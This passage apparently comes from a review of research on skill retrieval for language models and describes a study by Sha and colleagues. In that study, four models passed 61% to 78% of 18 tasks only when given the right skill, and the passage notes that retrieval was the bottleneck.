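Sha and colleagues ran a similar design with four of the five arms. They wrote 18 tasks, each requiring details from one research skill in their library, such as the dose of a reagent. Four models failed every task when given no skills, irrelevant skills or skills from the keyword search. With the right skill in the prompt, they passed between 61% and 78% of the tasks. The library always contained the right skill, but the keyword search covered only titles and returned material such as a TensorFlow recipe.

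Retrieval was the main obstacle on these tasks, and the results with irrelevant skills rule out extra text as the reason for the improvement. The tasks are an extreme case, because only the skill contained the answers and the models replied in a single step. The models still failed 22% to 39% of the tasks when given the right skill. Sha and colleagues did not test a second retriever, so their results show how much performance on these tasks could improve with better retrieval, but not how much of that improvement a real retriever would achieve.
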